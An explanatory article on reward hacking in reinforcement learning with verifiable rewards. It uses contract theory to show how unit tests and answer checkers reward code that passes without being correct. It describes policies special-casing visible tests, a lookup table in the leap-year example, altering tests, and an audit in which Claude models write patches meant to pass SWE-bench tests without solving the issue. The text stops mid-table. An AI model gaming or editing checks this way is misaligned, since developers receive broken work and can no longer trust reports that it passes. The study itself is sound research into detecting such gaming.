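# Unit tests and answer checkers as incomplete contracts: how automatic rewards are gamed

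## In what sense is a test suite or an answer checker a contract?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program, rather than a person, decides whether each output earns a reward. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a final answer with a stored one, or run code and check what it returns. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), RLVR has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers usually call the program a verifier, but "checker" is plainer and leaves open how much the program verifies.

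A checker rewards what it can measure, which is rarely everything the developer wanted. A model in training can therefore learn to collect rewards for work that is wrong or missing, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. Economists had already spent decades studying much the same problem in the pay of employees and suppliers, where they call it gaming. The economist George P. Baker modeled mathematically how pay tied to a faulty measure draws effort away from what the employer values. The tests that a developer writes for a programming task do part of the job of a contract, because they determine what earns a reward.

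### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible output a probability. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a simple form of the training loop, in which each question is paired with a checker. In each round, the training software draws a question and has the policy write several candidate solutions. The checker returns 1 for each candidate it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. Some developers add a further reward for laying the answer out in a required format. The software then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that accepted solutions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

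How hard the update pushes on a candidate depends on the rest of its group, at least in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this purpose. In the formula that Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, give for it, each candidate receives an "advantage":

advantage = (candidate's reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

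The update raises a candidate's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if its advantage is negative. To limit these changes, the algorithm clips the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities and applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model.

The reward is the only measure of quality in this calculation. If a candidate passed by using a shortcut, the update makes that shortcut more likely, along with everything else in the output.

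The older way of supplying rewards relied on human raters, or on a second model trained to predict the raters' preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the difficulty with raters as estimating what people want from noisy comparisons. When a checker replaces them, the signal is often less noisy, and the hard part becomes finding any accepted solution in a huge space of possible outputs. The same work adds that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A less noisy signal can therefore still reward the wrong outputs.

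### What the two main kinds of checker do

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite is a collection of unit tests. In Xu and colleagues' formalisation, the reward is 1 if the code returns the expected output on every input in the suite, and 0 otherwise. They point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. If the expected outputs are right, code that fails a test must have a bug, but code that passes them all may still fail on inputs outside the suite.

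An answer checker does a similar job for problems that end in a single answer. It extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with a stored reference answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the reward as 1 when the two are equivalent, where equivalence may allow for differences in formatting. A usable checker has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. The checker ignores the derivation, so a model gets full reward for a correct answer even if it guessed or made two errors that cancelled out.

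Whether a reward deserves to be called "verifiable" depends on what its particular checker leaves out. *Soft-SVeRL* calls such rewards reliable and says that the policy cannot directly manipulate them. This view is common, and the word "verifiable" encourages it.

### Why contracts have gaps

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. In the standard example, an employer and an employee have different interests, and the employer usually sees only an imperfect measure of the employee's performance, as Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016) explain in their popular account of the theory for the Nobel Prize in economics. The ideal remedy would be a complete contract, which would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. An agent seeking the highest pay would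 then do exactly what the principal wanted.

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the usual explanations for why nobody writes complete contracts. The parties cannot foresee everything that may happen. Even if they could, describing it all would cost too much. And a court can enforce a contract only if it can understand the terms and establish the facts.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives an example of a gap in a contract. A publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the decision falls to whoever owns the press. Grossman and Hart built their theory of the firm on the idea that ownership determines who decides what the contract leaves out.

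The other example comes from Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017). A power plant signs a long-term contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to say in advance which of them "pure" should exclude. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to dig, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The example is relevant to test suites because the mine can meet the terms without giving the plant what it needs, and the cheaper way of meeting them is the one that harms the plant.

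A contract can also have gaps when both parties know what happened. Contract theorists distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a third party, such as a court, can verify. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, credit the distinction to Grossman and Hart, in whose model each manager sees how much the other has invested in the relationship but neither can prove it to a court. In Tirole's example, a research unit delivers an invention to a client, and both can see whether it is valuable or useless. A court cannot, perhaps because the benefit disappears into the client's many other activities. So the contract cannot make payment depend on the invention's value, even though that value is the reason for the contract. It can make payment depend on something a court can establish, such as the licence fee. Moore and Hart (1988),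 in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, trace incompleteness to the same difficulty, since the parties may be unable to describe the possible states of the world well enough for an outsider to verify later which one occurred.

Not all economists accept that unverifiable facts must stay out of contracts. Tirole complains that the field has no clear definition of an incomplete contract, and he reports results in which the parties get round the court's ignorance. Their contract sets up a procedure in which each party announces what it saw and another may challenge the announcement, with consequences arranged so that honesty is in each party's interest. In theory this works for a wide range of facts, provided that several parties observe them and still have something at stake. The objection is strong against economists who think unverifiability settles the question, but weaker against applying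 the idea to RLVR, because in the ordinary training loop the checker returns a number and the model is updated without anyone announcing or challenging anything.

### Who plays which part

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed treating reward functions as incomplete contracts. They argued that a mismatch between a reward and what people value is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they matched economists' reasons why contracts are incomplete with reasons why rewards go wrong. Similar reasons apply to test suites. Test writers overlook edge cases, just as contract drafters cannot think of every contingency. Writing more tests costs money, as does drafting a more detailed contract. Contracts also leave out things that a court could not verify. Similarly, a developer may want code that a colleague will find easy to maintain,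 but nobody knows how to write a unit test for that.

In RLVR, the developer is the principal and the policy is the agent. The value is what the developer wants from the task, such as a function that works on whatever input its users supply. The checker is the enforceable term, and the reward is the pay. A program's quality is often observable, since a developer who read it might see that it was a fudge, but pay depends only on what the checker can establish. The checker therefore acts as both the contract and the court, though it applies the terms literally and cannot take into account what the parties meant. Courts and custom also add implied terms to human contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress, but a bare reward function has none.

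The gap between term and value is usually hard to measure because the value itself is hard to measure, which is why the developer used a checker in the first place. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that research on reward hacking mostly has to infer it from indirect evidence, because the true reward for an individual output is unavailable. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task simple enough to score both ways. The policy must combine a set of given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The proxy reward is 1 if the task's test file reports success. The true reward, which is withheld from training, is 1 only if the expression equals the target and uses the given numbers properly. The paper defines reward hacking as an output with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, which means the output satisfies the contract's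 term without providing the value the developer wanted.

The likeness is loose in several places, and some of them matter. A policy signs nothing. It has no outside option either: an employee who dislikes the terms can work elsewhere, and a policy cannot. Much of contract theory deals with bargaining between parties who can walk away, including most of what Grossman, Hart and Moore have to say about ownership and renegotiation, and that part has little purchase on training. A developer who finds a hole in a test suite can rewrite the suite without anyone's consent. (Finding the hole is another matter.)

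The larger difference is that a bonus gives an employee a reason to act, which the employee weighs against other reasons, while a reward changes the policy itself. The policy need not foresee the reward or want it; an output that happened to pass simply becomes more probable. Gaming in the economist's sense usually involves an agent who understands the scheme and exploits it, but in RLVR a shortcut only has to turn up among the sampled outputs and pass. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note a difference: human agents bring their own interests to a contract, whereas the designer of an AI system sets its goal, so in principle their goals are aligned. They conflict when the stated reward diverges from the intended value. That divergence is the part of contract theory needed to understand RLVR, and it applies despite all of these differences.

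### Three programs, one reward

A developer might ask a policy to "write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year." The checker consists of three unit tests, which the policy can see: 2023 should return no, 2024 yes, and 2000 yes. Here are three programs the policy might write.

| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | 1900 (no test) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule: years divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400 | no | yes | yes | no (right) | 1 |
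| Every fourth year: years divisible by 4 | no | yes | yes | yes (wrong) | 1 |
| Lookup table: the three tested years and their expected outputs | no | yes | yes | error | 1 |

The checker gives all three programs a 1, but they differ in how often they are right. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and 97 of those years are leap years. The full rule gets all 400 right. The every-fourth-year program finds 100 leap years, so it is wrong less than one per cent of the time, and a developer might use it for years without noticing. The lookup table is right for three years and useless for all others.

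Suppose the policy's group of four candidates consists of these three programs and one that returns "no" for every year, which fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the failing one gets about −1.73, so the update reinforces the lookup table as strongly as the correct rule. If the fourth candidate had also passed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the update would not have discouraged the lookup table. The reward doesn't favour the full rule over the other passing programs, so if the policy comes to prefer it, the reason is what the policy already tended to write. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that when a checker accepts some wrong outputs, reward can go up during training while correctness goes down.

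Researchers have to watch for solutions like the lookup table. When Khalifa and colleagues tried their trained models on ordinary programming problems, they left up to three test cases per problem visible and hid the rest. They had another language model flag any solution that copied specific values from the visible tests into its code or returned a fixed value designed to pass them.

The every-fourth-year program is a different kind of failure, since a human beginner could write it in good faith. The checker scores an honest mistake and a deliberate dodge the same way, so the update is the same too. A fourth test, on the year 1900, would catch the mistake. It would also catch the lookup table, unless the policy could see the new test and add a fourth entry to the table.

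Even the full rule is correct only if the task applies the Gregorian calendar to all years. That calendar introduced the exception for century years in 1582. Under the older Julian calendar, 1500 was a leap year, but the full rule returns "no" for it. A historian dating a letter from February 1500 would want "yes". Neither the three tests nor the developer's sentence specifies which calendar to use.

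## How does Baker's theory explain the gaming of a performance measure?

The leap-year tests rewarded something narrower than the developer wanted. Economists had seen the same fault in many pay schemes before they had a theory of it. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, adds later cases from a paper he wrote with Baker and Kevin J. Murphy. In one, the American retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

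The standard model of incentives could not describe what went wrong at Sears. In that model, an agent's output depends on effort and luck, and the principal bases pay on that output. The main difficulty is that a bonus exposes a cautious agent to bad luck, so the principal has to balance incentives against insuring the agent. Gibbons points out that "output" here means everything the principal cares about except wages, and that the model assumes someone can measure it. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, dropped that assumption and asked what happens when pay depends on some other quantity.

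### A bonus on the wrong quantity

The model has one agent, one kind of effort and one performance measure. Events run in this order:

1. The principal offers pay of S + bP, where S is a fixed salary, P is measured performance and b is the bonus rate, the pay for each unit of P.
2. The agent learns the state of the world, ε, which stands for whatever affects how much good the effort will do. For a mechanic, it might be the condition of the car that has just come in.
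3. Knowing ε, the agent chooses an amount of effort, e.
4. The effort produces value V(e, ε) for the principal and measured performance P(e, ε), and the principal pays according to P.

The contract cannot mention V, because no court could establish it. It cannot mention ε or e either.

The algebra is short if value and measured performance both rise in proportion to effort. Write Vₑ for the extra value that one more unit of effort produces, and Pₑ for the extra measured performance. Economists call these marginal products, and both depend on the state. Suppose also that effort costs the agent ½e², so that each further unit is harder than the last. One more unit then earns the agent bPₑ and costs e, and the agent stops where the two are equal:

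e = bPₑ

The principal would have liked the agent to stop where the cost of another unit equals its value, at e = Vₑ.

To find the best bonus rate, take the total surplus, meaning the value produced minus the cost of the effort. Salary and bonus drop out of it, since they only move money from one party to the other. Substituting the agent's choice and averaging over states (E stands for the average) gives

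average surplus = b·E[VₑPₑ] − ½b²·E[Pₑ²]

which is largest at

b* = E[VₑPₑ] ÷ E[Pₑ²].

The same formula is easier to interpret when it contains a correlation. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of each marginal product across states, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

b* = (μᵥμₚ + ρσᵥσₚ) ÷ (μₚ² + σₚ²).

The best rate is higher when effort's effect on the measure (Pₑ) is more strongly correlated with its effect on value across states. If the two effects are unrelated, the best rate falls as Pₑ becomes more variable, because the agent works too hard in some states and too little in others.

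This derivation does not assume that the agent fears risk. In the older theory, a principal facing a risk-neutral agent, one who cares only about average pay, could simply sell the agent the whole business for a fee. The agent would then keep everything the effort produced and so choose the right amount of effort. This works only if the agent can collect V. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, credit Baker with showing that the remedy fails when value is too poorly observed, so an incentive problem remains even without risk aversion.

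Adjusting b does not solve it. The bonus rate is a single number that multiplies Pₑ in every state, whereas the right effort is Vₑ in every state. No single number can turn one into the other unless the two are proportional throughout. The share of the attainable surplus that the best rate secures is

E[VₑPₑ]² ÷ (E[Vₑ²]·E[Pₑ²]),

which reaches 1 only in the proportional case.

The agent's knowledge of ε both helps and hurts. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a working paper on how firms choose managers, describes the trade-off in terms that go back to Baker: strong incentives make a manager respond more to private information, but an imperfect measure directs part of that response towards whatever is easiest to score. In RLVR, the prompt corresponds to ε. The policy receives the problem before producing its output, so it can do honest work on problems where that passes and use a trick on problems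 where only a trick passes.

### From wasted effort to gaming

In an example with two equally likely states, one unit of effort is always worth 1 to the principal, but it adds 1.5 to the measure in the first state and 0.5 in the second. The average of VₑPₑ is 1 and the average of Pₑ² is 1.25, so b* is 0.8. At that rate the agent puts in 1.2 units of effort in the first state and 0.4 in the second, while the principal would want 1 in each. The surplus is 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. Raising the rate to 1 would bring effort in the second state closer to 1 but push effort in the first further above it, reducing the surplus to 0.375.

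This agent wastes effort but does nothing we would call gaming. Baker applied the model to patents, which make a better example of gaming. Suppose a laboratory wants valuable inventions and pays its scientist for each patent. In some weeks the scientist works on a deep problem, where a unit of effort is worth 2 to the laboratory but adds only 0.5 patents. In other weeks the scientist works on trivial variations on old products, where a unit of effort adds 1.5 patents but is worth nothing. Only the scientist can tell which kind of week it is.

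On average, a unit of effort still yields one patent and one unit of value, as in the first example. But the best bonus rate is now 0.4, at which the scientist spends 0.6 units of effort on the trivial variations and 0.2 on the deep problem. The surplus is then a tenth of what was attainable. At a rate of 1 the surplus is negative, so the laboratory and the scientist together would have done better with no bonus.

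The table keeps the measure fixed and changes only where the value lies.

| Value of a unit of effort when it adds 1.5 to the measure | Value when it adds 0.5 | Best rate | Share of attainable surplus at best rate | Share at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 36% | 20% |
| 0 (trivial patents) | 2 (deep problem) | 0.4 | 10% | −12.5% |

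In Baker's account, a well-informed agent games a performance measure when the measure responds most to effort in the states where effort is worth least. The agent need not be dishonest or break any rule. The scientist, for example, files real patents.

### Why a measure that tracks value can still be a bad one to pay on

The ρ in Baker's formula is the correlation between effort's marginal product on the measure and its marginal product on value, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between the measure and value themselves. Whether patents are a good basis for a laboratory's pay, for example, depends on whether the effort that would raise the patent count would also raise value. The laboratory could not establish this just by finding in its old records that scientists with more patents had also made more valuable inventions.

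Gibbons, drawing on a later paper of Baker's, gives the example of accounting earnings and a firm's share price. The business cycle moves both, so they may be highly correlated. Paying a manager based on earnings still encourages the manager to neglect long-run projects, whose value is reflected in the share price but not in this year's earnings. Shared noise can therefore raise the correlation between a measure and what the firm values without making the measure a safer basis for pay.

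A measure may also be informative only while nobody's pay depends on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, recount Baker's example of a school system that gives its pupils standardised tests but doesn't use the scores to reward teachers. The scores are informative, but paying teachers for them would encourage teaching to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may have this incentive even without a direct reward, since they may expect good scores to lead to a raise or a better class.

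In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke developed a statistical test based on this idea. They estimated how the association between a measure and the organisation's true goal changes once the organisation introduces the measure. Their data from a public-sector organisation were consistent with distortion.

The same caution applies to a test suite. Passing may track correctness well among programs people wrote in good faith but less well among those produced in training, because training searches for whatever passes, including programs that no conscientious programmer would write. So a developer who runs the suite on a thousand good-faith programs and finds that nearly all those that pass are correct has not shown that the suite is safe to train on.

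### Many activities instead of many states

The 1992 model has one kind of effort and many states. For code, it is more natural to model several tasks on which a programmer could spend effort. This changes the mathematics little because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom observe, an agent who makes a different decision in each state is equivalent to one who chooses a list of efforts. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a model with many tasks to describe a performance measure by two numbers, one for its distortion and one for its risk.

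Budde (2006) sets out the model in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. The agent chooses efforts a₁, a₂ and so on. The list d = (d₁, d₂, …) gives the value of a unit of each effort, and y = (y₁, y₂, …) gives the amount that unit adds to the performance measure. The agent's cost is half the sum of the squared efforts. With a bonus rate b, the agent therefore chooses a₁ = b·y₁, a₂ = b·y₂ and so on. The proportions of the efforts depend only on y, and changing b scales all the efforts equally.

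Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and call the result d·y. The surplus is then b(d·y) − ½b²(y·y), and the best rate is

b* = d·y ÷ y·y.

Gibbons shows that, with d and y drawn as arrows from the same point, this rate is the length of d divided by the length of y, times the cosine of the angle between them. The ratio of lengths depends on the units, so a measure that counts pennies needs a rate a hundred times smaller than one that counts pounds. The cosine measures how well the arrows align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case no bonus on that measure can do any good.

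With a risk-neutral agent, the best rate secures a share of the attainable surplus equal to

(d·y)² ÷ [(d·d)(y·y)] = cos² of the angle.

Baker used the cosine as his index, and Budde squared it so that it can be read as a share. For a risk-averse agent, a second factor, also between 0 and 1, accounts for noise in the measure. That factor matters little for a policy trained to raise its average reward.

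### Three ways to spend effort on a program

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the results of Baker and of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI alignment in general. A small example, with invented numbers, is enough to show how they work on a test suite. Let there be three activities:

- getting the core behaviour right;
- handling the edge cases;
- special-casing the visible tests, as the lookup table did for the leap years.

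The developer values the first two equally and the third not at all, so d = (1, 1, 0). The suite tests ordinary inputs, all of them visible, and no edge cases. Both work on core behaviour and special-casing raise the score, so y = (1, 0, 1).

Here d·y is 1 and y·y is 2, so the best rate is ½. The agent puts half a unit of effort into core behaviour, half a unit into special-casing and none into edge cases. This produces a value of ½ at a cost of ¼, for a surplus of ¼. With a perfect measure, the agent would put one unit each into core behaviour and edge cases, for a surplus of 1, so even the best rate for this suite achieves only a quarter of the attainable surplus. At a rate of 1, the agent puts one unit each into core behaviour and special-casing, and the effort costs as much as the value it produces, leaving no surplus.

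The developer can repair the suite by adding an edge-case test that special-casing can't pass, or by making special-casing useless, for instance by hiding the inputs.

| Test suite | y | Best rate | Share of attainable surplus at best rate | Share at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| With an edge-case test | (1, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| With special-casing made useless | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
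| With both repairs | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the edge-case test is the better single repair if the developer can also choose the rate. At a fixed rate of 1, the two repairs are equally valuable, because adding the edge-case test doesn't change how much special-casing the agent does.

The benefit of the new test depends largely on its being hard to special-case. If it is as visible as the others, and a unit of special-casing now earns the reward for both kinds of test, then y becomes (1, 1, 2). The share at the best rate is only a third, and at a rate of 1 the surplus is −1, which is worse than with the original suite. A more complete contract can therefore give worse results when rewarded at full strength if the additions are also easier to game. Changing the tests themselves would be a fourth activity in the model, with a zero in d and perhaps a very large number in y.

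These fractions may not be reliable, because they assume that the three activities are equally difficult and independent, and neither assumption is very plausible for code.

### When one activity makes another cheaper or dearer

Budde's paper is mainly about the second assumption. He replaces the simple cost with one in which effort on one activity can change the cost of effort on another, described by a square table of numbers K. The share becomes

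(d·K⁻¹y)² ÷ [(d·K⁻¹d)(y·K⁻¹y)],

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K. The agent's efforts are now proportional to K⁻¹y instead of y, and the ideal efforts to K⁻¹d instead of d. The formula is the earlier one adjusted for that. What counts is how closely the agent's efforts match the ideal efforts, and a measure can look badly misaligned and still produce a fairly good match.

In his example, the principal values only the first of two activities, d = (1, 0), while the measure counts both equally, y = (1, 1). The squared cosine of the angle between d and y is ½. But the activities are complements, so doing one makes the other easier. Even under a perfect measure, the agent would do some of the second activity because it helps with the first. The ideal ratio of efforts is two to one, while the distorted measure produces one to one. The index corrected for complementarity is ¾.

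Both kinds of interaction seem likely in code. A programmer who has understood the core problem has already done part of the work of handling its edge cases. If those two activities are complements of the same strength as Budde's, the original suite's share rises from a quarter to three sevenths, because the agent now does some edge-case work that no test rewards. Special-casing, however, competes with core work for the same lines of code. If each makes the other harder to the same degree, the share falls to a sixth. The tests are the same in both cases, so predicting how badly a suite will distort requires knowing what the agent finds easy as well as reading the tests.

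Holmstrom and Milgrom had already studied the case in which activities compete for a fixed supply of attention. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the idea said that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. (A footnote records a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own rating.) For a risk-neutral agent with one measurable activity and one unmeasurable one, their formula for the best rate reduces to

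b* = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of another unit of measurable work, and B₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasurable work. The ratio in brackets, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasurable work that each extra unit of measurable work displaces. If the ratio is 1 and both kinds of work are equally valuable, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the measure is.

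Their first proposition describes a more extreme case, in which a fixed wage is best even if the worker is indifferent to risk. A homeowner hires a builder. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into them. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between these activities. With a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for a sensible division and get it. But with any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder gains by spending every hour on finishing on time, which makes the job worthless.

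The result needs strong assumptions, including that attention moves freely between tasks and that the agent does some honest work unpaid, but the prediction that follows is familiar. Prendergast (1999), a survey of research on incentives, groups Baker's model with Holmstrom and Milgrom's under the name "multi-tasking" and reports that the theory predicts little explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many opportunities to shift their effort. RLVR developers have nonetheless applied automatic rewards to complex work. They can't switch to the equivalent of a fixed wage, because a policy learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output.

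### Where the piece-rate analogy stops

Baker's contract is a piece rate, which pays the same amount for each extra unit of measured performance. A pass/fail test suite instead gives a program that passes nine tests out of ten the same reward as one that passes none, and it gives no extra reward for improving a program that already passes all ten. Gibbons distinguishes gaming caused by the shape of a pay scheme from gaming caused by the measure, and a pass/fail checker can allow both. As an example of the first kind, a salesperson whose bonus depends on reaching a yearly quota has no reason to sell more that year after reaching it.

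Training softens the step because it acts on the probability that an output passes, which can rise gradually, but the incentive is still not constant. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that, with a pass/fail reward, GRPO's average update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of passing a given question. The slope of that function is 1 ÷ √(p(1−p)), which equals 2 for a question the policy passes half the time and about 10 for one it passes one time in a hundred. This slope is the nearest thing to a bonus rate, and it depends on the policy's success rate on each question. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division by the reward's standard deviation, which produces this slope, as an automatic adjustment of step size. Under either interpretation, a rise of one percentage point in the pass rate counts for about five times as much on the hard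 question as on the one passed half the time, and the rare pass on a hard question may well be a shortcut.

The other difference is that Baker's main advice is to lower b when the measure is distorted, but under GRPO, shrinking the reward has no effect. Suppose a pass earns 0.5 instead of 1 in the earlier group of four, so that the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation both halve, so the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference either, because subtracting the mean removes it. The advantages therefore don't depend on S or b in the contract S + bP, only on which outputs did better than others and by how much relative to the spread. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two outputs in a group, all that matters is which one scored higher.

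There are small exceptions. The formula in *EXPO* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so a reward shrunk to about that size would start to have less effect. And if the reward has several parts, changing the weight of one part usually matters, because it changes the ranking or spacing of outputs. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a case where it doesn't. Its agents received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed the main task, the attempts differed mainly in this extra reward, and normalisation scaled it up to full size. Reducing its weight didn't change the update until the extra reward became as small as the other minor terms.

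A developer who wants weaker incentives has to get them from some other part of the training set-up. The following analysis tries to apply Baker's logic to training and is not an experimental finding.

Developers can weaken the incentive by raising β, the coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this training. This does roughly what lowering b does in Baker's model, because the effect of the reward depends on its size relative to the penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories, shows how normalisation changes that balance. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. If developers remove the division and leave β unchanged, the penalty dominates and suppresses improvement. The penalty also resembles Baker's effort cost, since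 for small changes it grows with the square of the distance moved. Making an output common therefore incurs a large penalty if the reference model would almost never produce it.

But the developer doesn't bear that cost in the way an employer ultimately bears an employee's. An employee's hours are a real loss, and Baker is right to subtract them. In the three-activity example, a full-strength rate yields no surplus only because of that subtraction. Before costs, its value is 1, twice the value at the "best" rate of ½. In this model, a developer who cares about the finished programs but not about how far the policy has moved would have no reason to weaken the incentive. The argument for weak incentives in RLVR must rest on something else, such as damage to abilities that the checker doesn't test, or competition between good outputs and bad ones.

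Outputs compete because their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that on some problem the starting model writes an honest passing solution 10 per cent of the time, a special-cased one 5 per cent of the time, and a failure otherwise. If training could adjust each output separately and reached the exact optimum of average reward minus β times the penalty, it would multiply the odds of every passing output against every failing one by the same factor, e^(1/β). With β at 1, honest solutions would rise to about 22 per cent and special-cased ones to about 11. With β at ½, the figures would be about 38 and 19. A smaller β, which makes the incentive stronger, produces more of both, but on a single problem the ratio stays at two to one. Real training adjusts shared parameters across thousands of problems, and the ratio can shift towards special-casing because it also passes on problems where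 the policy has no honest solution. Those problems are Baker's bad states, in which the agent's actions raise the measure without adding value.

The other way to weaken the incentive is to train for fewer steps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes this for proxy and true rewards in general. As training raises the proxy, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. The important quantity is the angle between the two reward functions, just as in Baker's later model it is the angle between lists of marginal products. A developer who knows an upper limit on that angle can calculate when to stop training, before the true reward begins to fall. But the calculation has to assume the worst true reward function the limit allows, so if the actual one is closer to the proxy, stopping early gives up some of the true reward.

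## How often do unit tests accept wrong code?

Baker's cosine compares what each activity is worth with what it adds to the measure. Nobody can list all these values for a real test suite, so researchers instead measure how much of the code that passes the tests is wrong. Their estimates range from under 1 per cent to more than half. Much of the variation comes from differences in who wrote the code and what the researchers counted as wrong.

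The problem is older than language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that fixes bugs by searching for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes the failing tests pass. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", and call it "correct" only if it does what the program is supposed to do. Long and Rinard analysed two early repair systems and found that plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Another study in the review found that novice programmers also wrote patches that overfitted the tests.

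### From three tests to a hundred

Early benchmarks for code-writing models had very few tests. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, averaged 9.6 per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus to add more tests. ChatGPT proposed awkward inputs for each problem, and a program altered these to produce many more, for instance by changing a number by one or deleting an item from a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. HumanEval's average rose to 764 tests per problem, and the pass rates of the 26 models tested fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 per cent, depending on how many attempts each model had.

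One problem was to return the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data structure that doesn't preserve order. On HumanEval's few test inputs, the elements happened to come out in order, so the program passed. Like the every-fourth-year program, this is a mistake a human could make in good faith.

Liu and colleagues also added preconditions to the problems, such as a rule that a number must be greater than zero. They called these "contracts", a term from software engineering. Without them, the new tests could have failed a program for its behaviour on inputs that the problem was not meant to cover.

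MBPP, another set of short Python problems, has even fewer tests per task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1, compared with 105.4 in the EvalPlus extension. Developers use MBPP to train models as well as to test them, and Zhang distinguishes the errors caused by missing tests from random errors in the reward. Random errors average out over many attempts, but a suite with a missing test accepts and rewards the same wrong program every time the policy writes it.

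### Asking a model to pass without doing the work

In SWE-bench, a benchmark of larger tasks, a model writes patches for bug reports, known as issues, from open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI, two sets of tests grade each patch. The first set should fail on the old code and pass once the patch resolves the issue, while the second checks that the patch has broken nothing else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. Each task comes with a reference solution, which is the fix that the project's developers adopted.

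Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how easily a model can get wrong patches past these tests. The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and works like this:

1. An attacker model receives the issue, the tests for it and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposes up to three patches that should pass without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own software runs the tests on those patches.
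3. A program compares each passing patch with the reference and throws out any that are the same.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs the script on both versions and counts the task as "hackable" if any passing patch gives a different result from the reference.

The attackers were models from Anthropic's Claude family.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue states |
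|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
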